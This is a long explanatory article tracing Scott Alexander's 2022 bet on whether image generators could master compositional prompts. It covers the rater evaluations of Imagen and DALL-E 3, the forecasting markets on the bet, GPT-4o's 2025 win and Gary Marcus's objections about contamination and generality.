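Surge AI began, "just for fun", by showing people the pictures and asking them to guess the prompts. In the sample of guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, and several people noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, not in his grip. They guessed that the robot and the cat were on a stage or a countertop, not in a factory. They saw the llama's bell around its neck or hanging from its snout. The raven was on the robot's head, and the key looked to them like a cane, an umbrella or a donut. Nobody guessed that the robot farmer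 was a farmer or in a cathedral, and its basketball looked orange and seemed to hover above its hand.

The guesses are useful because people who already know the prompt tend to find what they are looking for. Chen admitted that he hadn't noticed how the fox was standing. But scoring a generator by them is harsh, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. Someone may see that the robot is looking at the cat and not think it worth mentioning.

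In the main test, ten raters looked at each picture alongside its prompt and judged whether it was accurate. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The tenth said it didn't look much like an oil painting and the place didn't look much like a factory. Seven of the ten accepted each of two other cat pictures.

The raters split five to five on the llama prompt. The best picture had a round object near the animal's rear, but the raters who rejected it doubted that the object was a bell, or thought the robot might be holding it. Some also thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. The raters rejected every picture for the other three prompts. None of them saw lipstick on the fox, although Surge AI acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper versions of the pictures.

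Ten raters are enough to judge the cat picture but not the llama picture, which split them five to five. That split is compatible with anything from about a quarter to three-quarters of all such raters accepting the picture. The uncertainty didn't affect the outcome, because Imagen would still have been one short with the llama included. A vote is also a different standard from the one in the bet's terms. If the scene had to be correct in every particular, one rater's objection to the factory, if right, could have been enough to fail the cat picture too.

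Surge AI also compared Imagen with DALL-E 2. It ran the robot versions of the prompts on DALL-E 2 and asked twenty raters to judge on a five-point scale which set of pictures was more accurate. The raters didn't know which generator had made which set.

| Prompt | Alexander's score for Imagen | Ten raters on Imagen's best picture | Twenty raters' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Rejected | Imagen |
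| Cat | Pass | 9 accepted | Imagen, slightly |
| Llama | Pass | 5 accepted | Imagen |
| Fox | Fail | Rejected | DALL-E 2 |
| Farmer | Pass | Rejected | DALL-E 2, slightly |

Alexander had scored it three to nothing for Imagen, whereas the raters favoured Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. They slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the farmer prompt, which he had counted as a pass for Imagen alone. Some raters gave DALL-E 2 credit for farm plants in the background. DALL-E 2 won the fox prompt because a few of its foxes wore lipstick.

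The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The twenty raters judged each group of pictures as a whole, including how well it matched the style, while only the best picture counted under the bet. DALL-E 2 could also have beaten Imagen with the raters on a prompt that both failed under the bet.

The cat prompt divided the twenty raters because of the ambiguity that the reader had pointed out in June. DALL-E 2 tended to put the hat on the robot, and Imagen put it on the cat. One rater explained that DALL-E 2's pictures were much better if the robot was supposed to be wearing the hat, and Imagen's if the cat was. Both readings are grammatical. Alexander obviously meant the cat, since a man in a top hat would have made a poor test of binding, but neither a person nor a generator could infer that from the sentence alone. Imagen's only clear pass was on this prompt, so its score depended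 on a reading that the wording didn't require.

Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt clearly met the terms, that the llama prompt was arguable, and that the bet should stay open. It offered to raise the stakes if Alexander wanted to resume, and invited Marcus to take the other side. It named no sum, and no new bet seems to have followed.

### The retraction and Marcus's reply

The bet's terms left disputes to Gwern and gave Surge AI no role, but Alexander accepted Surge AI's findings. In a notice preserved in the archive's entry on *Edwin Chen*, Alexander wrote that most people thought one or two of the pictures matched their prompts, "rather than the 3 I claimed". He withdrew his claim to have won, apologized to Vitor, added the episode to his public list of mistakes, and said he would return to the bet in or before 2025.

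Marcus had already attacked the claim, and his objections would have applied even if the raters had agreed with Alexander on all three pictures. Marcus (2022) compared Imagen to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, published the same week as Alexander's announcement. The horse was watching its trainer and stopped tapping when he tensed up. People believed the horse could do arithmetic until a psychologist tested it properly, and Marcus thought Imagen needed proper testing too.

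He had several complaints about the method. Alexander had used only five prompts and given the generator ten tries at each, which no school would allow in an exam. Alexander had run several generators and reported the one that came closest to supporting his view. He had also tested only prompts that DALL-E 2 failed, so he couldn't have noticed if Imagen did worse on prompts that DALL-E 2 got right. Davis had made the same objection to Alexander's tests of GPT-3 that spring.

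The complaint about trying several generators is serious. If four generators with independent results each get 5% of their pictures right, each has a 32% chance of scoring three out of five, and there is a 79% chance that at least one does. The terms did let Alexander choose the best generator. A reader suggested doing this fairly by using the first round only to pick the winner, then running the prompts again on that generator alone.

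Marcus's comparison with coin flips is weaker. He pointed out that a fair coin comes up heads five times in a row once in 32 tries, so a short run of successes proves little. But a coin comes up heads half the time, while a picture would hardly ever show a cat in a top hat by chance. Three real passes would have been good evidence that Imagen had some ability to combine the parts of a prompt, but would not have established how reliably it could do so. Passing three prompts out of five is statistically compatible with passing anything from about 23% to 88% of similar ones.

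Marcus also accused Google of giving a friendly writer exclusive access while it ignored sceptical scientists. Alexander denied this, saying that he had begged people to run his prompts, and that a reader who worked at Google had asked permission and then run them exactly as he requested. He had received ten pictures per prompt and published four, and he said the other six didn't change much. He wrote that any fault was his own, and worried that accusations of trickery would make Google less willing to help amateurs. He stood by the phrase "some evidence", but agreed that Marcus made sensible points about how much anyone can learn from five examples.

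For real evidence, Marcus wanted Google to let outside researchers test Imagen on Winoground, the test built from rearranged captions. Its lead author, Tristan Thrush, had offered to help Google run it and had heard nothing for almost four months. Marcus guessed that Google had tried the test privately and failed, but he had no evidence for that. He also didn't discuss a technical obstacle. Winoground requires a model to match existing pictures with captions, and Imagen makes new pictures, so someone would have had to adapt Imagen first. Researchers did adapt Stable Diffusion for matching tests the following year.

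A good score on one test would not have satisfied him either. He expected neural networks to do well on examples close to their training data and fail on more distant ones. He cited Minerva, a Google mathematics system that could multiply two-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. Earlier systems had reached perhaps 60% on some test of compositionality without mastering it. His standard was a public demonstration that a machine could relate the meaning of a sentence to its parts as well as a five-year-old can.

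## 2023: forecasters expect a win, and DALL-E 3 falls short

Alexander had said he would return to the bet in or before 2025. In December 2022 he opened a contest of fifty questions about the coming year, including whether an image model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) gives the general rule that Alexander would judge every question. He left this one to Chen, the founder of Surge AI, whose raters had led Alexander to withdraw his claim of victory a few months earlier.

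### What the forecasters expected

The contest had two stages. In Blind Mode, entrants had until 10 January 2023 to give each question a probability between 1% and 99%. They could spend at most five minutes on a question and could not look at prediction markets or one another's answers. Metaculus hid its forecasts until the same day. Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 of Prediction Contest* reports 3,295 entrants. In Full Mode, which ran until 1 February, people could use any source they liked, including the Blind Mode answers.

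In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one entrant listed seven questions, including the one about the bet, where the main uncertainty was how the evaluator would rule. The entrant wanted to know how the evaluators had ruled on similar questions. For the image bet, that information was already public because Surge AI had published its verdict on Imagen.

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) drew forecasts from 85 people. It shows a community prediction of 90%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 86% and 91%. The prediction is undated, but Metaculus keeps updating it until the question closes, so it is probably from 31 December 2023.

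Manifold's traders were less confident. In mid-February 2023 a trader who bet on No found someone willing to buy Yes at 71%. By January 2024, when the traders were waiting for Chen's decision, the price was 62%. Chen decided that no model had won, so each forecast's Brier score is simply its square:

| Forecast | Date | Chance of a win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Mid-February 2023 | About 71% | 0.50 |
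| Metaculus | Probably end of December 2023 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Manifold | January 2024 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Coin flip | Any | 50% | 0.25 |

All three forecasts scored worse than a coin flip would have, and Metaculus's score was more than three times as bad as that. Manifold's last price implied a 38% chance of No, compared with 10% for Metaculus's forecast. The actual outcome was about four times as likely on Manifold's figure, which is mild evidence that its traders judged this question better. They also had a few extra days to trade after Metaculus closed its question.

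Across all fifty questions, Metaculus's forecasts from early 2023 would have placed in the 99.5th percentile of the contest and Manifold's in the 89th, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). An entrant who answered 50% to every question would have scored very slightly better than average, and would have beaten both sites' final figures on this question.

Manifold's last price was 62%, which is unusual for a market at that stage. In each of the 37 other markets Manifold lists from the 2023 contest, the last price was either at most 17% or at least 90%. The year was over, so no new generator could change the answer, but traders still didn't know which generators Chen would test, how the new pictures would come out, or how strictly he would judge them.

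### Two prompts out of five

Chen (2024) reported the results on 8 January 2024 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. For each prompt, Surge AI had collected ten pictures from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2, and ten from Midjourney. Five raters judged the accuracy of each of the hundred pictures. DALL-E 3 could draw people, so the prompts didn't need to replace them with robots.

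| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | What went wrong in DALL-E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No key in the raven's mouth or anywhere else on its body |
| Cat | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | One cat had no top hat |
| Llama | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No bell on the tail or near it |
| Fox | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No fox both held and wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Most basketballs looked orange |

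DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short of a win, and Midjourney was much further away. Midjourney merged the man with the cat in several pictures and the astronaut with the fox in most of the sample Chen published. In one of its farmer pictures, the sun was a basketball and the trees had basketballs for roots.

DALL-E 3 had improved unevenly. It passed two of the three prompts that mainly test attribute binding and failed both that mainly test relations. With so few prompts this could be a coincidence, but neither relation failure was a close call for the raters, because the bell was never near the tail and the key was never near the raven's mouth.

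Eleven of DALL-E 3's fifty pictures were correct, or 22%. If the five prompts had been equally hard, a generator with that success rate would have won the bet more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 lost because nine of its eleven correct pictures were of the cat, and the best-of-ten rule counted only one correct picture per prompt. A forecaster who knew roughly how often DALL-E 3 succeeded overall, but not how much that varied between prompts, could easily have been far too confident of a win.

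Bad luck may also partly explain the failure on the fox prompt. Suppose DALL-E 3 could draw that scene correctly one time in ten, drew the cat and the farmer correctly at the rates observed, and had no chance on the other two prompts. Its chance of winning would have been about 58%, or 36% if it could draw the fox correctly only one time in twenty. Ten failures are too few to tell these cases apart, and at the higher success rate Manifold's 62% would have been nearly right.

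### The fox that floated and the fox with a cherry

Two of the ten fox pictures came close, and Chen expected arguments about both. He asked whether someone who had never seen the prompt would think that the astronaut was holding the fox in the fifth picture, or that the fox was wearing lipstick in the seventh.

To find out, he showed both pictures to members of Surge AI's image team, who write detailed prompts for training image generators, and asked them to describe what they saw. He published two typical descriptions of each. In both descriptions of the fifth picture, the fox is floating, in front of the astronaut in one and beside the astronaut in the other. One mentions red lipstick. In the seventh picture, both people saw the astronaut holding the fox, but neither saw lipstick. One thought a cherry was popping out of the fox's mouth, and the other thought the fox was sticking out its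 tongue.

The fifth and seventh pictures therefore each seem to have had the detail the other lacked. A picture with the fox wearing makeup as in the fifth and held as in the seventh would have won Alexander the bet.

This is better evidence than the guesses about Imagen's pictures, which mostly left details out. One person who described the fifth picture did leave out the lipstick that the other noticed, but on the points that decided the verdict, the descriptions give a different account of the scene. In them, the fox is floating, and the red thing at its mouth is a cherry or a tongue.

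The exercise still has limits, because Chen selected the descriptions and didn't report how the five raters had voted on either picture. The objection that the fox is "floating" is also weak, since the scene is in outer space, where a fox would float even if an astronaut had a hand on it.

### Was Chen too strict?

Many people who had bet on a win were furious. In his 2025 account on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes a commenter who asked "Are you kidding me?" and another who called Chen an asshole. Their anger is understandable, since one generous decision about a fox would have reversed the result.

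A more serious objection was that asking people to work out the prompt from a picture is a much harder test than asking whether the picture fits the prompt, which is all the bet's terms required. The trader who bet on No in February 2023 had already made this objection about the Imagen evaluation. This trader agreed that Imagen had not won, but concluded that Chen would be hard to satisfy and saw that as a reason to bet No.

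The terms favour Chen, however. They required a scene "correct in every particular", so a picture of an astronaut next to a fox fails if the prompt has the astronaut holding it. The contest question also stated that Chen had to be satisfied, so nobody who bet on it could complain that the standard was his. In the ordinary ratings, which the blind descriptions supplemented, the five raters compared each picture with its prompt and accepted none of the fox pictures.

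Chen wasn't strict about everything either. He passed the farmer prompt on the strength of two pictures, even though he thought that the red basketballs in them could have been redder. He also wrote in the same report that he was still confident the models would win the bet by 2025. (He was less sure that the five prompts were a good measure of how well a model understands images.)

Alexander didn't contest this verdict, though he stood to gain from a lenient one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311*, he told readers that Chen had tested the generators and found them "not quite there". Looking back in 2025, he thought the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

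In late 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* still called Chen "a very strict grader" and raised the concern that a basketball might not be red enough for him. However, he had given DALL-E 3 the benefit of the doubt only on colour.

### Why the forecasts were too high

Forecasters may have expected a win because they relied on Alexander's claim in September 2022 that Imagen had already drawn three of the scenes. If he was right, the models needed no further progress to win in 2023. Surge AI's raters found that Imagen had drawn only one, and by their count the models had to manage two more within the year. Alexander had also written on Astral Codex Ten that he would be surprised if image models got stuck at Imagen's level, which made further gains sound likely.

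But Alexander withdrew the claim before the contest began, and the question named the man who had disputed it. Forecasters relying on the old claim should also have lost confidence once they could try DALL-E 3. Manifold's price fell only about nine points between February 2023 and January 2024, and the Metaculus forecast was probably still at 90% when the question closed. In January 2024, Alexander mentioned "widespread speculation" that the latest generators had won, which suggests that people were reacting more to new pictures than to his old announcement.

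Forecasting on Metaculus did not enter anyone for Alexander's prizes, so the prizes don't explain the 90% either. Several readers pointed out that a prize for the top score rewards exaggeration, because answering 90% when 70% is right improves an entrant's chance of coming first if the event happens.

Overestimating the models better explains the forecasting error, at least on Metaculus. DALL-E 3 failed the raven and llama prompts completely, so Chen's standards made no difference there. Anyone could have discovered this by running the prompts. The trader who had bet on No did so before the verdict, generating just two pictures per prompt. Those ten pictures gave a good forecast of Chen's results: one prompt clearly passed, one could have gone either way, one looked as though more tries might fix it, and two looked hopeless.

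The outcome depended heavily on the judge. Two prompts were out of reach and one was safe, so for a win the judge had to pass both of the others. If those two verdicts were independent, a 62% chance of winning meant about a 79% chance of passing each (0.79² ≈ 0.62). That figure could be somewhat lower if the same leniency or strictness decided both. Traders who had seen DALL-E 3's pictures could reasonably have thought the chances were that good, though Chen's verdict on Imagen should have made them cautious.

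A 90% chance of winning required about a 95% chance of success on each of the two doubtful prompts. That was too confident even for a forecaster who expected a lenient judge, because the generator still had to produce a good enough picture within ten tries. The forecast would have made sense only if another generator could draw the raven or the llama. The question covered any image model, and Chen tested two, but neither he nor Alexander mentioned a model that had drawn either one by the end of 2023.

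Forecasters therefore seem to have made both mistakes, in different proportions. A modest misjudgment of Chen, or bad luck with the fox, easily explains Manifold's last price. To reach 90%, Metaculus forecasters must also have overestimated what the generators could do.

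## 2024 to mid-2025: how the bet was won and what had changed in the models

In January 2024, Chen counted DALL-E 3 as one prompt short of winning the bet. The next reports came from amateurs who tried Google's newer generators. A Discord user called askwho said that Imagen had passed the test in September 2024, but hadn't posted the pictures and couldn't remember all the details. Askwho said the model was Imagen 2, but Alexander guessed from the date that it was Imagen 3.

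In December 2024 a user of the forum LessWrong ran the five prompts on Imagen 3, published the pictures and counted four passes. Alexander counted three when he reviewed the same pictures in his 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten.

| Prompt | DALL-E 3, scored by Chen | Imagen 3, scored by the LessWrong user | Imagen 3, scored by Alexander | GPT-4o, scored by Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
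| Cat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fox | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The two scores for Imagen 3 differ only on the fox picture. The LessWrong user was happy with it, but Alexander saw no lipstick. Both failed the raven picture, the user because of several mistakes in the arrangement of the scene and Alexander because it wasn't stained glass.

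The LessWrong test was harder than the bet in that Imagen 3 made only four pictures per prompt, and Google's content filter blocked some of those. A generator that gets a scene right one time in ten has a 34% chance of at least one success in four tries, compared with 65% in ten. More tries at the raven could only have raised the score.

Three passes were enough to win, so Imagen 3 would have won on either count, but neither scorer was an agreed judge. Alexander had $100 at stake, and in 2022 he had seen a bell on a llama's tail that half of Surge AI's raters could not find. This time someone with no stake agreed with him about the llama, the prompt that raised the score from two to three. He could not reach Chen for confirmation, so he let the bet run its full length. He could have asked Gwern, the judge named in the terms, but the terms also set the test for 1 June 2025, and he had already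 claimed victory too early once.

### Five first tries

On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Alexander, it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try and matched the requested styles much better than earlier generators.

Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". He hesitated only over the basketball, which looked somewhat orange. He accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which makes red look more orange. He cited colour constancy, people's tendency to allow for the light when they judge an object's colour.

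Several readers graded the pictures more strictly. One insisted that the ball was an ordinary orange basketball. Another gave GPT-4o four out of five, pointing out that the dark lines representing the metal strips between the stained-glass panes often didn't join up. A judge who rejected both pictures would still have passed the other three, and GPT-4o had nine unused tries at each prompt.

GPT-4o drew all five prompts correctly on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the bet required. A generator that draws each scene correctly one time in ten would win under the best-of-ten rule 77% of the time, but would get all five right on the first try only once in 100,000 tests. Five out of five is compatible with any success rate above about 57%. So GPT-4o was probably right more often than not on prompts like these, but five pictures are too few to tell whether its success rate was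 60% or 99%.

Alexander's post wrongly gives the release date of "ChatGPT 4o" as May 2025. OpenAI released the image generator on 25 March 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). In a blog post of the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that OpenAI had announced the GPT-4o model in May 2024 with impressive sample pictures, then took more than ten months to let people make their own. The mistake doesn't affect the bet, because the terms only required the best generator available on 1 June.

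### Vitor concedes

Alexander announced the result on Astral Codex Ten on 8 July 2025, and Vitor conceded in the comments. Marcus objected to the wider conclusions, but he granted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won the specific bet.

Vitor thought the terms pointed in the right direction but the five prompts were a bit too easy. Vitor admitted to having been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and argued that the result would have gone the other way with a two-year deadline. That is probably true, since DALL-E 3 had two passes in January 2024 and Alexander's account contains no claim of three before September. However, OpenAI had already shown GPT-4o's pictures in May 2024, and the terms left some room for judging by a company's demonstrations.

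Vitor also denied ever agreeing that robots could stand in for people, though by 2025 this no longer mattered to the result.

Vitor conceded the bet but still considered compositionality one of the main weaknesses of current AI, in text as well as pictures. He gave an example from programming. Asked to add a small feature to a script, Anthropic's model Claude explained its changes clearly, then returned a script about half the original length that didn't run. Claude had followed the instruction to add something but not the unstated instruction to keep everything else.

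### Two predictions, not one

In 2022 Alexander had made two different predictions about how the problem would be solved. He first guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of the problems. Then, in his June post announcing the bet, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs" (the full title listed in the archive's entry on *Gary Marcus*), he expected a bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 to solve them.

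The title is about size in general, while the earlier guess is about the language model, the part of the system that handles words. That guess could be right even if the part that draws never grew, or if the language model improved for some reason other than size.

To test the claim about size, a developer has to build several versions of one generator that differ only in size. Between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o, developers changed the size, the training data and the design, so the improvement might have come from better data or the new design.

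### Larger models in 2022

Imagen was the first of these systems to do noticeably better than DALL-E 2 on the bet's prompts. Its text encoder was T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters. The network that generated the initial small image had 2 billion, and the two that enlarged it had 1 billion in total, so the text encoder held about 60% of the system's parameters. Saharia and colleagues kept T5-XXL fixed and trained only the image networks.

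T5-XXL turns a prompt into a sequence of lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. The image network can draw on the whole sequence at every step as it removes the noise. When Saharia and colleagues reduced the sequence to a single list, the pictures got worse and matched their prompts less well. This makes sense for a prompt like the one about the fox, because a single list has to hold the astronaut, the fox, the lipstick and the connections between them, while a sequence can keep information about each word separate.

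Google's Imagen team tested whether the choice of encoder mattered by training one version of the generator with T5-XXL and another with CLIP's text encoder. The two versions scored similarly on automatic measures using ordinary photo captions. The team then compared them on DrawBench, its own set of 200 harder prompts, some of which came from Marcus, Davis and Aaronson's tests of DALL-E 2. Human raters preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories. This pattern is consistent with the explanation that CLIP's encoder represents word order poorly, since ordinary captions rarely depend on word order.

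This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, however. Language models like T5-XXL are usually much larger than the text encoders of systems like CLIP, but they are also trained on far more text and on a different task. Any of these differences could explain the raters' preference.

Saharia and colleagues tested size separately and found that each increase in the text encoder's size improved both the quality of the pictures and their match with the prompt. Enlarging the image network helped less, so this evidence for scale supports Alexander's guess about language models more than his broader claim. But the researchers measured most of these gains with CLIP's automatic score for how well a picture fits a text. Because CLIP has trouble with word order, a higher score may mean only that more of the right objects are present.

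Google's other generator, Parti, used a different design. It represents an image as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list that each describe a small part of the image. Parti is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the tokens one at a time, each based on the prompt and the earlier tokens, as a language model predicts words. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into a picture.

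*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes how Google enlarged Parti up to 20 billion parameters. Picture quality and the match between picture and prompt improved consistently as the model grew. Because the basic design stayed the same, this supports "size solves flubs" more directly than any comparison between rival systems.

Imagen had about 7.6 billion parameters in total, well under half of the largest Parti's 20 billion. On a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs, where lower is better, Imagen scored 7.27 and Parti 7.23. Alexander also gave Imagen three passes on the bet's prompts and Parti two. These results don't show that size was the most important factor. The systems differed in training data as well as design, so nobody can say exactly what made up for Imagen's smaller size.

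Neither system was big enough, or good enough in other ways, to win in 2022. Surge AI's raters found only one clear pass in Imagen's pictures, so a much better language encoder, which already existed when Alexander made his guess, did not solve most of the problems by itself. A small test in July 2025 suggests the same. A reader of Alexander's blog ran the five prompts on Flux.1, a 2024 generator that uses T5 alongside CLIP, and reported that it failed nearly all of them, but didn't say how many tries it got.

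### Better captions for DALL-E 3

OpenAI worked on the training data for DALL-E 3. Web captions are often useless for learning which property goes with which object. A photo of a woman in a red coat holding a black umbrella may be captioned "Paris, day three", and a generator can learn nothing from that caption about coats, umbrellas or their colors.

OpenAI's researchers described their solution in a 2023 paper on DALL-E 3. They trained a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions of pictures, including the background and the colours of objects. They used this model to write new captions for the training pictures, then trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. DALL-E 3 worked best with long prompts because it had learned from long descriptions. A language model therefore expanded users' short requests before passing them on.

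To test the effect of the captions, the researchers trained otherwise identical generators on original and machine-written captions. The generators trained on detailed machine-written captions scored higher on CLIP, the same crude measure Google had used. DALL-E 3 also beat DALL-E 2 on the attribute-binding prompts in *T2I-CompBench*, which are more relevant to the bet than CLIP scores. But that test compared whole systems, and the researchers warned that DALL-E 3 had other improvements whose effects they hadn't measured separately.

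The method's obvious weakness is that the generator can learn only what the captioning model gets right. OpenAI's researchers found the captioning model unreliable about where objects were, and DALL-E 3 had the same trouble with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". DALL-E 3's results on the bet fit this fairly well, since it did better on the binding prompts than on the relations.

Alexander's prediction, which was also about DALL-E 3, failed. OpenAI didn't publish the system's size, but it had changed how the system learned. Three of the five problems remained despite this change.

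### Pictures from a language model

With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT's language model wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate image generator, so anything the prompt left out was lost. GPT-4o removed this step. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that handles text, pictures and sound and was trained on all of them together. The network is autoregressive, like Parti. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that using an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT, rather than a diffusion model like DALL-E, is a "fundamental difference".

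According to the launch post, OpenAI trained the model on online pictures and text together, so that it learned how pictures relate to each other as well as to words. OpenAI then used "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run to improve the model's behaviour, but didn't say what that involved.

A sample picture in the same post offers a clue about the design. It shows a woman writing on a whiteboard, and the text, which OpenAI supplied in the prompt, sketches a system in which a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) produces tokens and a diffusion model turns them into pixels. If GPT-4o works like this, the language model determines what goes where and diffusion fills in the detail. DALL-E 2 also worked in two stages, so the difference would be in how much the intermediate step can express. But OpenAI included the picture to show how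 well the model renders handwriting, and didn't present it as documentation.

Generating images token by token can't fully explain GPT-4o's success, because Parti did that in 2022 and passed two prompts at most. It also wasn't necessary if Alexander was right to give Imagen 3 three passes, since Imagen 3 was a diffusion model. Parti lacked GPT-4o's general language model and much broader training. This plausibly made the difference, because a network that can answer questions about who is wearing the lipstick can use the same knowledge when it draws. OpenAI says the design lets the generator use everything GPT-4o knows, but it published no experiment that tests this.

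OpenAI published very little measurement of how well GPT-4o follows prompts. The systematic tests in the addendum cover safety and bias. OpenAI said that other systems struggle with five to eight objects while GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20, and that GPT-4o binds objects more tightly to their properties and relations. The evidence was a grid of 16 items, including a blue star, a red triangle and an orange cat in a black baseball cap. OpenAI labelled this picture "Best of 5", and some of its other examples were the best of eight or about 16. Because OpenAI chose these pictures from several attempts, they don't show how often GPT-4o follows such prompts, only that it can.

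### How much of the win was size

The win gives limited support to the literal version of "size solves flubs." Larger versions of Parti and larger text encoders in Imagen did follow prompts better, but no generator passed three prompts merely by being a bigger DALL-E 2. Google replaced the text encoder, while OpenAI rewrote the captions and then moved image generation into a language model. The cleanest test would have been a much larger DALL-E 2 with the same CLIP encoder and captions, but OpenAI never released one. There is some reason to doubt that it would have worked, because making CLIP bigger would not have changed its training objective.

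Alexander's defenders can fairly reply that he was arguing against people who thought the field needed something entirely different. On that looser reading, he did well. All the changes were routine for AI companies, and nothing OpenAI has published about GPT-4o mentions the explicit symbols and grammatical rules that Marcus favoured. Vitor had called the problem "AI-complete", but GPT-4o drew the five scenes though it was far from human-level AI. Still, predicting that ordinary engineering would succeed is different from predicting that larger models would, and it is much harder to prove wrong.

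The guess about a better language model has more evidence behind it. Replacing CLIP with T5-XXL produced the clearest improvement that human raters found on hard prompts. Enlarging Imagen's text encoder helped more than enlarging its image model. The system that passed all five prompts was a language model, and even DALL-E 3, whose main advance was in its training data, relied on a language model to expand its prompts.

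Alexander picked the right component to improve but badly underestimated how much improvement it needed and how long that would take. He had expected the problems to disappear after a few months of research. By his own count, Imagen 3 reached three passes about two and a half years after his guess, and GPT-4o's image generator came out almost three years after it. GPT-4o is also far more than a "slightly" better version of DALL-E 2's text encoder.

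OpenAI is in a position to know how much scale contributed to GPT-4o's result, but outsiders can't tell from the five pictures. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, the computing power it used, or the pictures and captions it trained on. It also hasn't explained the post-training, which could have involved thousands of people correcting exactly this kind of mistake. If a small version of GPT-4o with the same data and post-training failed the five prompts, that would be good evidence that size was important, whereas if it passed, the credit would belong mostly to the data and the design.

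## From July 2025: whether five published prompts show a general ability

Alexander opened his July 2025 victory post by recalling a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus replied the next day that Alexander had won the bet but had shown nothing about mastery. He called the argument a motte and bailey, meaning that Alexander had proved the modest claim that a generator could draw five particular scenes, then acted as if he had proved the bolder claim that generators can now draw whatever scene a sentence describes.

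Marcus had thought the bet stupid from the start, because a developer can train a model on any failure it knows about. The five prompts had been public for three years, long enough to end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A company can also pay contractors to produce extra training examples of a known problem. Even without contamination, a few correct pictures proved little to Marcus, because a system can reach the same answer in many ways.

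He then wrote a new prompt for a stage with five characters in a fixed order. From left to right, they were a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o got the scene wrong in all four tries. In its first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when Marcus asked it to find the errors.

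Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models. He conceded that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. It had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

### A harder fox

Alexander had already published an example of GPT-4o failing. He had asked it for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a headline about Alexander winning his bet. The fox was supposed to have a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o put the raven on a sort of extra shoulder, almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

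He didn't think this counted against his general view, set out in the same post on Astral Codex Ten, that what people call real understanding is pattern-matching with deeper patterns, so generators differ from people in degree. He compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long prompt once and tries to keep it all in working memory. He noted that language models could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones, which is about where people fail too. He expected the problem to go away once AI could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and carry on. He admitted that he couldn't prove any of this, and that the comparison has an obvious weakness because the generator has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

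Readers who reran the fox prompt got mixed results. One got a more convincing shoulder but had trouble with the red ball. Another reported that Flux.1 drew everything correctly on the first try, although a different reader had just found that it failed nearly all of the bet's easier prompts. A third used Google's Gemini to fix Alexander's picture in two steps, first adding a raven to the other shoulder and then removing the misplaced one. This is close to the procedure Alexander had in mind, except that a person planned the steps.

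The fox and stage results are hard to interpret, because even a generator with a general ability would fail long prompts fairly often. The stage prompt has about twelve requirements: the five characters, their order, the arm, the legs, the heads, the two acts of carrying and the missing wheels. If a generator met each requirement 90% of the time, independently, it would get a prompt with five requirements right 59% of the time (0.9⁵) but the stage prompt only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). It would fail the stage prompt four times in a row about 27% of the time.

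Some of the twelve demands are also harder than anything in the bet. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) asked GPT-4o for a white bicycle with no wheels and nothing else. The first picture still had the front wheel.

### Old prompts and new ones

If GPT-4o won the bet because its training covered those five prompts, it should do much worse on new prompts of the same difficulty, whereas if it has a more general ability, it should do about as well. GPT-4o passed the prompts people had discussed and did less well on the others, which Marcus took as evidence for the first explanation. But his stage prompt was much harder as well as new, so GPT-4o's failure on it is consistent with either explanation.

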